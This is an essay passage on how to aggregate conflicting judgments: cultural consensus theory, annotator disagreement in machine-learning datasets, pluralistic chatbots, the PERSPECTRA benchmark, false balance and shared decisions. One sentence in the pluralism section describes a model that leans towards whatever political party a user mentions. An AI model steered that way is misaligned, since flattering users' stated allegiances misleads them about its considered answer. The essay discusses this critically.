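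Harding's approach is most convincing as advice about which questions to ask and where to look for evidence. It can correct omissions and concepts that suit only the people in charge, and it may lead to a new anchor, such as a test of the fish. It is less reliable as a rule about whose answers to believe. The poorest family in town may have read the same misprinted newspaper as everyone else, and people can disagree about who counts as marginalised. Suvarna and colleagues go further and treat group members' labels as the correct ones. That is reasonable when the question is whether a post would be toxic to that group, since members know more about how such posts affect them. But the members agreed with one another only moderately, so choosing them didn't produce a single answer.

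Disclosure doesn't remove bias, but it lets other people allow for it. A town could publish who answered its survey, what it asked them, what "unsafe" meant, the probability it reached, the threshold it used and whose answers it discarded. A reader who knows that the probability was 0.3 and the threshold 0.1 can apply a different threshold, but can't do so from the word "unsafe" alone. Language models often give people only the conclusion. *Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2024) describes how InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, blended conflicting claims into smooth, confident statements. Researchers have begun to check disclosure in their own field. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examined how language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 reported their annotators, including whether they described discarding anyone's answers and how they resolved disagreements.

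People can disclose only the biases they have noticed. *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* proposes a version of disclosure for chatbots, out of concern that training on community feedback would teach them to treat popular claims as true. Developers would reward a model for pointing out that a claim is controversial and acknowledging opposing views, but not for taking a side. According to the post, this wouldn't bias the content of the model's beliefs. It would probably introduce less bias than rewarding popular answers, but a model can learn which claims are controversial only from some population, and one trained on the views of a sixteenth-century town would have had no reason to flag the medical use of leeches.

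## Aggregates that keep more than one answer

A chatbot that flags controversial claims needs a way to recognise a controversy. Suppose forty residents fill in a questionnaire about a river and no two give the same answers. They may share one set of beliefs and make scattered mistakes, or they may form two groups that each answer consistently. Models that assume a single underlying truth treat every departure from it as an error. Anthropologists can't safely assume a single truth, because they often don't know in advance what the people they study believe, and those people may not all believe the same things.

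### A test for one consensus

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a method now known as cultural consensus theory. They start by assuming that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally hard. Each person has a competence D between 0 and 1, the probability that they know the answer in the key, and anyone who doesn't know it guesses. On yes-or-no questions, two people then agree with probability

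D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2.

Doubling this and subtracting 1 removes the agreement that guessing would produce and leaves D₁D₂. Researchers calculate this corrected agreement for every pair of people, put the results in a square table, and find the table's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of each separate pattern of agreement. If there is only one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second, the others should be small, and every competence in the first pattern should be positive.

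Suppose six residents answer four yes-or-no questions about the lead in the river: whether it exceeds the limit, whether the factory is its main source, whether the old pipes are its main source, and whether an army dump is its main source. If all six answer yes, yes, no, no, every pair has a corrected agreement of 1, and the table is six rows of six ones. To find an eigenvalue, we give each resident a weight, multiply each entry in a row by the weight of the resident in that column, and add up the row. If the six totals equal the original weights multiplied by a single number, that number is an eigenvalue. With weights of 1, every row adds up to 6, so the first eigenvalue is 6. The others are 0 because this one pattern explains all the agreement.

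Suppose three residents blame the factory, as before, and three others blame the pipes and answer yes, no, yes, no. Within each group, the corrected agreement is still 1. A resident who blames the factory and one who blames the pipes agree on two questions out of four, so their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, the same as guessing. If we give the three who blame the factory a weight of 1 and the others 0, the totals are 3 for the first three and 0 for the rest, so 3 is an eigenvalue. Reversing the weights gives a second eigenvalue of 3, so the test for one consensus fails. No set of competences could have produced this table, because perfect agreement within each group requires everyone to have a competence of 1, and then the two groups would agree with each other too.

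Other divisions show why the test has several parts, and what it can miss.

| How six people answer | First two eigenvalues | Does one consensus pass? |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 6 and 0 | yes |
| Three against three, agreeing on half the questions | 3 and 3 | no |
| Three against three, agreeing on nothing | 6 and 0 | no, because three competences are negative |
| Three against three, agreeing on nine questions in ten | 5.4 and 0.6 | yes |
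| Five against one, agreeing on six questions in ten | 5.05 and 0.95 | yes |

When two groups give opposite answers to everything, a single answer key fits perfectly if one group is always wrong, but the table can't show which group that is. Requiring competences to be positive excludes this case. But two groups who agree on nine questions in ten can pass the test even if they always disagree on the tenth, so a long questionnaire mostly about the weather could hide a split over the factory. Five hundred residents against a hundred would give the same ratio as five against one, and the method would treat the hundred as knowing little. A careful analyst might detect the split by noticing that the second eigenvalue is much larger than the third. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed a way to judge the fit without relying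 on the ratio.

Romney and colleagues tried their method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. Without the answer key, the method estimated competences that correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and it answered 39 questions correctly. Its one error was to judge true the claim that the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most students believed.

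Romney and colleagues also used interviews in which people in a Guatemalan town had classified 27 diseases. The first pattern accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in answers about whether each disease was contagious, and the next for 8 per cent, so the 24 people seemed to share one set of beliefs. For answers about whether each disease needed a hot or a cold remedy, the figures were 23 and 20 per cent, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values. The other 12 people also failed the test on their own, which counts against a split between two schools of medicine. They concluded that these people had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies. A failed test can therefore mean that a group has no shared set of beliefs, as well as that it has two.

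A consensus can pass the test and still be false. All 24 people said that gastritis wasn't contagious, and the method's confidence in every classification was above 0.9999. Yet one of the main causes of chronic gastritis is a bacterium that passes from person to person. The method recovered what the townspeople believed, which is what an anthropologist wants, but medical evidence is still needed to determine whether the belief is true.

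### Letting the data set the number of groups

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) presents iDLC-CCT, a model that estimates how many consensuses there are when people don't share one, and who belongs to each. The model assigns each person to one "culture", which has a consensus rating for every item. A person's impression of an item is their culture's rating plus an error, which is larger for difficult items and less competent people. The model also allows for people who use only the ends of a rating scale or mark everything high.

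The older theory treats every question separately, so it can't predict what a culture would think of a new item. Gürkan and Suchow represented each item by an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that other researchers had trained, and each culture by a list of weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives that culture's consensus on the item. If a culture dislikes jokes with certain features, the model can predict that it will dislike another joke with those features. The number of cultures isn't fixed in advance, because a statistical device called a Dirichlet process lets the model add another when the ratings seem to require one.

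They tested it on 40 sets of ratings, covering jokes, the healthiness of foods, technological and everyday risks, the effectiveness of leaders, and first impressions of computer-generated faces. When the model predicted ratings of items new to it, a version with one culture explained 33 per cent of the variation on average, and the version with several explained 41 per cent. The typical error fell from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model found more than one culture in every set, and about five on average, though in 23 sets at least half the people belonged to the same one.

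This is good evidence that allowing for groups helps prediction a little, but weaker evidence about how many groups exist. For jokes, the model found twelve cultures but predicted no better than it did with one. It found five for the hair colour of the faces, though it seems unlikely that there are five traditions of judging hair colour. In the ratings of leaders, it found only one culture when it no longer allowed for differences in how widely people used the scale. The model also assigns each person to exactly one culture, but someone may share some beliefs with their workmates and others with the parents at their children's school.

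### Two consensuses and one river

The residents have formed two consensuses, one blaming the factory and the other blaming the pipes, perhaps because each group reads a different newspaper. But the lead has only one main source. A chemist could compare the isotopes of lead in the river with those in the pipes and in the factory's waste. If they matched only the factory's, the consensus about the pipes would be wrong, but both eigenvalues would remain 3 until somebody changed their mind.

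The same eigenvalues could arise if two groups meant different things by "unsafe", in which case both might be right. They could also arise if the groups disagreed about whether health should come before wages, and value pluralists would say that neither group has to be mistaken. We can't tell these cases apart just by seeing that people agree within groups and disagree between them. Gürkan and Suchow write of "multiple 'ground truths'", but they have in mind subjects where a consensus makes something true, such as who counts as a group's leader. The idea fits food and technology less well, because a whole culture can be mistaken about what will make its members ill.

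An aggregate that keeps several answers needs a reason to keep each one beyond the fact that a group gives it. When accounts only complement one another, a single merged account may be enough. In *Narrative Consolidation*, Finger, Cortes and colleagues (2025) used computers to merge the four Gospels' accounts of Holy Week into one story. When a program had a timeline of the events, choosing the longest account of each one worked very well. But the researchers chose this material partly because they found no significant contradictions in it within their timeline. For sources that do conflict, they suggest setting the versions side by side when there is no good reason to choose between them.

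### Reporting views by weight

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy covers such cases. Editors must not take sides in a serious dispute. They attribute each significant view to the people who hold it and give it space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. An article on the town might say that the public health institute blames the factory and that one consultant blames the pipes, and give the institute's view most of the space if most reliable sources agree with it. The number of residents or editors who hold a view doesn't affect how much space it gets. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't discuss the modern belief that the Earth is flat.

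Like labelling claims with "according to", attribution of this kind doesn't by itself let readers find mistakes. Wikipedia partly avoids this problem by telling editors not to present facts as opinions. If nobody seriously disputes that the lead exceeds the limit, editors should state it as a fact, without attribution. The policy therefore produces one answer to some questions and several to others, and editors have to decide which questions get only one.

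### Keeping annotators' disagreements

People who build machine learning datasets have usually merged conflicting labels before training. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes how this affected GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five annotators gave five different responses to the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", including gratitude, admiration, and a mixture of excitement and joy. The dataset's makers kept any label that at least two people had chosen, so the final label was "approval", which three of the five hadn't chosen. If they had required three votes, the comment would have had no emotion label.

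A language model trained on the official labels matched them better than 87 per cent of the annotators did. Kucharski points out that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining answers, not how to recognise emotions better than people. He suggests stating whose judgment a model should copy, treating the combined label as the target in its own right, or predicting the whole spread of answers.

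Training a model to predict the spread of annotators' answers requires only a small change. Suppose three annotators in five call a post toxic. Developers can keep all five answers instead of labelling the post "toxic", penalise the model by −log of the probability it gave to each answer, and average the penalties. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.99, the average is about 1.85. If it gives 0.6, the average is about 0.67, the lowest possible, so training pushes the model towards the share of annotators who gave each answer.

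A share of 0.6 doesn't show which annotators disagreed. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's label separately while sharing most of the network between them. Across seven tasks, this did at least as well as merging the labels first, and it better indicated where people would disagree. The same year Mitchell Gordon and others proposed "jury learning", in which the user of a model chooses what kinds of people sit on an imaginary jury, and the model predicts their verdict. When practitioners chose the juries, 14 per cent of the verdicts changed.

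These methods preserve mistakes along with opinions. An annotator who misread a post counts as much as one who thought hard and disagreed. Asking people twice would help separate careless errors from considered disagreement. Romney and colleagues report that when James Boster had Aguaruna gardeners in Peru name varieties of manioc, the people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when tested again. Dissent that disappears the second time is probably noise, while dissent that persists may be a real difference of view or a firmly held mistake.

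### Three kinds of pluralism in a chatbot

Taylor Sorensen and others (2024) described three ways a language model could be pluralistic, and *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scheme. Suppose someone asks whether the town should close its factory. An Overton pluralist model, named after the range of opinions a society finds acceptable, gives every reasonable answer in one reply. A steerable model answers from a requested standpoint, such as a trade unionist's. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so if 60 per cent of the residents want the factory closed, it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time.

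These aggregates suit different purposes. A distributional model could stand in for an opinion survey, but it is an odd source of advice, since each person who asks may hear only one view, chosen by chance. It is worse still on matters of fact. If 30 per cent of residents believe a newspaper's misprint, a perfectly distributional model will repeat the misprint to 30 per cent of the people who ask about the lead. Steering is harmless when a user asks to hear the unionist's case. But a model that leans towards whatever party the user mentions is also being steered, even though nobody asked for it, and the user may mistake the result for the model's considered answer.

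Ordinary training seems to work against the distributional kind. Nie and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human feedback concentrated models' answers to survey questions on a few options or made their writing more alike. Some methods narrow the range on purpose. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) collected several answers to the same question from one model and mapped where the texts agreed and differed. For biographies, they built a new answer from the parts that enough of the texts shared. This made the biographies more accurate, because a detail that appears in only one version is often invented. The same procedure applied to five answers about closing the factory could delete the best argument for the minority side.

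To report several views, a system also has to tell them apart. PERSPECTRA tests this with 762 opinions on 100 disputed topics from the debating site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion five ways in the style of related Reddit comments, which gave 3,810 short arguments. Twelve models had to count the distinct opinions in a mixed paragraph, match an argument to the opinion it came from, and decide which side a paragraph favoured overall.

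| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count of opinions | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Average error in the count | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Matching an argument to its opinion | 85.4% | 90.6% |
| Matching it to the right side | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Overall side of a paragraph | 76.4% | 85.6% |

Nie and colleagues write that people beat every model by a clear margin. This is true for the exact count, the exact matches and the overall side, but the best models did slightly better than people on the other two measures. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

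On the 47 paragraphs where every model miscounted the opinions, 71.5 per cent of the models' answers were too high. One paragraph contained eight arguments about schools but only four opinions, since four of the arguments were versions of the complaint that pressure to conform harms pupils' mental health. A system that made this mistake with residents' letters would count each new phrasing as another view, giving the most talkative group extra weight. Models also misidentified the side of some arguments that begin with a concession. If a resident writes that closing a factory would eliminate jobs but that children's health matters more, a model may put her on the factory's side. Of the 34 paragraphs whose side every model got wrong, 20 had this structure.

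People counted the opinions correctly less than half the time, which suggests that the right number is sometimes unclear. Kialo lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, but an argument that hunters' fees fund both could belong to either. The count therefore depends partly on how finely we divide opinions.

### Diverse groups of AI agents

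Keeping several answers may also help to find a single correct one. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from one extremely capable agent. Their best example is the stomach ulcer. For decades doctors debated whether the cause was excess acid or bacteria. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on them nearly stopped. If everyone had followed the best evidence available in 1960, it would have stopped completely. But a few people kept working on the idea, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced evidence for a bacterial cause.

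Singer and Garzino Demo think that a varied group searches more of the possibilities and avoids settling too early. It can also let some members take risks while others check the results, and one investigator would find it hard to do both. They rely partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In Hong and Page's model, each agent improves a solution until it gets stuck, then passes it to another agent, who may improve it further. The best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places, so under certain conditions a team chosen at random from a large pool does better than a team of the best.

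The conditions are demanding. Whenever a solution isn't the best one, somebody in the pool must be able to improve it, and all the agents must agree on which of two solutions is better. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that these assumptions leave little to prove. The need for a shared standard also limits how far the theorem applies to plural aggregates, because it describes agents who differ for a while and end with one answer. That fits the search for a cause of ulcers, where a trial can show who was right, but not a town whose residents disagree about what makes one plan for the factory better than another.

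Whether AI agents differ enough is an empirical question, and Singer and Garzino Demo offer arguments and historical cases but no experiment. They accept that asking one model to criticise itself isn't enough, because the critic shares its gaps, and they recommend agents with different training data and designs. But separately developed models often make the same mistakes, and even agree about random strings of characters, which suggests that choosing models from different suppliers won't be enough to get this variety. Singer and Garzino Demo still seem right that a group trying to discover something should keep considering an unlikely hypothesis for longer than an encyclopedia should cover it. Under Wikipedia's rule, an article on ulcers in 1970 would have included little about bacteria, which would have been reasonable for a reader who wanted to know what the evidence then supported.

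### False balance

The same habit does harm when the question is settled. In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined articles about global warming printed by four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent of them gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain all of it, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. Each article could quote both sides accurately and still mislead readers about the state of the evidence, a problem known as false balance.

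Weighting the answers may not be enough to remedy this. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, all participants saw how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less difference between the questions on which experts nearly all agreed and those on which they were divided. An AI system that gives one paragraph to each view could have the same effect, even if it carefully states that one view has far more support.

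For a settled fact, it seems better to give one answer with its probability, and to mention dissent only where it helps the reader understand the evidence. This depends on someone judging correctly that the matter is settled. In 1970, many doctors would have said the cause of ulcers was settled. An aggregate that reported the probability and the reasons for it would at least have made it easier to see how much rested on one study.

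### Deciding which views count

Every plural aggregate depends on a single answer to the question of what to include. Wikipedia's editors have to agree on which sources are reliable, and an Overton pluralist model needs a boundary around the "reasonable" answers. Nie and colleagues avoided drawing their own boundaries by taking the opinions from Kialo, which left the decision to that site's users and moderators. A designer could list several answers to the question of which views count, but a person or a rule must eventually decide which answers belong on that list.

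A monist might say, with some truth, that pluralism only hides a single perspective in the choice of which views to include. If the factory's owners make that choice, they can leave out closure and still present three sincere-looking options for keeping the plant open. But it takes less agreement to decide that a view deserves a hearing than to decide that it is correct. The mother and the welder disagree about closing the factory, yet each can see that the other has a serious reason. They could probably agree on a list that included both views and left out a proposal to move the river. The choice also does less damage if people can see and challenge it, which is harder when a company builds it into a chatbot's training than when editors argue over it on a public page.

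### Acting on one answer

People can make some decisions separately. Once parents and anglers know how likely the water is to be dangerous, they can each decide what to do. But the town has to decide together whether to close its factory or keep it open, and it will still have to choose if a report sets out two reasonable answers.

Such a report can still narrow the choice. Suppose the town has four plans, and a grant would pay for any filters or pensions. Residents who put health first and those who put livelihoods first rank the plans as follows.

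| Rank | Health first | Livelihoods first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close, with pensions | Keep open, with filters |
| 2 | Close, without pensions | Keep open, unchanged |
| 3 | Keep open, with filters | Close, with pensions |
| 4 | Keep open, unchanged | Close, without pensions |

Both rankings put closure with pensions above closure without them, and filters above no change. The town can drop the two worse plans without deciding how much health is worth in wages. The rankings don't settle the choice between closure with pensions and filters, so the town has to vote, bargain, or let an elected council decide. It might also try the filters for a year, since closing a factory later is easier than reopening one.

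The town can keep the other answer on record after it decides. Courts issue one binding judgment and publish any dissents beside it. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in railway carriages, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. His opinion didn't help the passengers at the time, but later lawyers could use his arguments, and in 1954 the Court ruled against segregation in public schools. If the town chose the filters, it could likewise record why some residents wanted closure and what lead level next year would show that they had been right.
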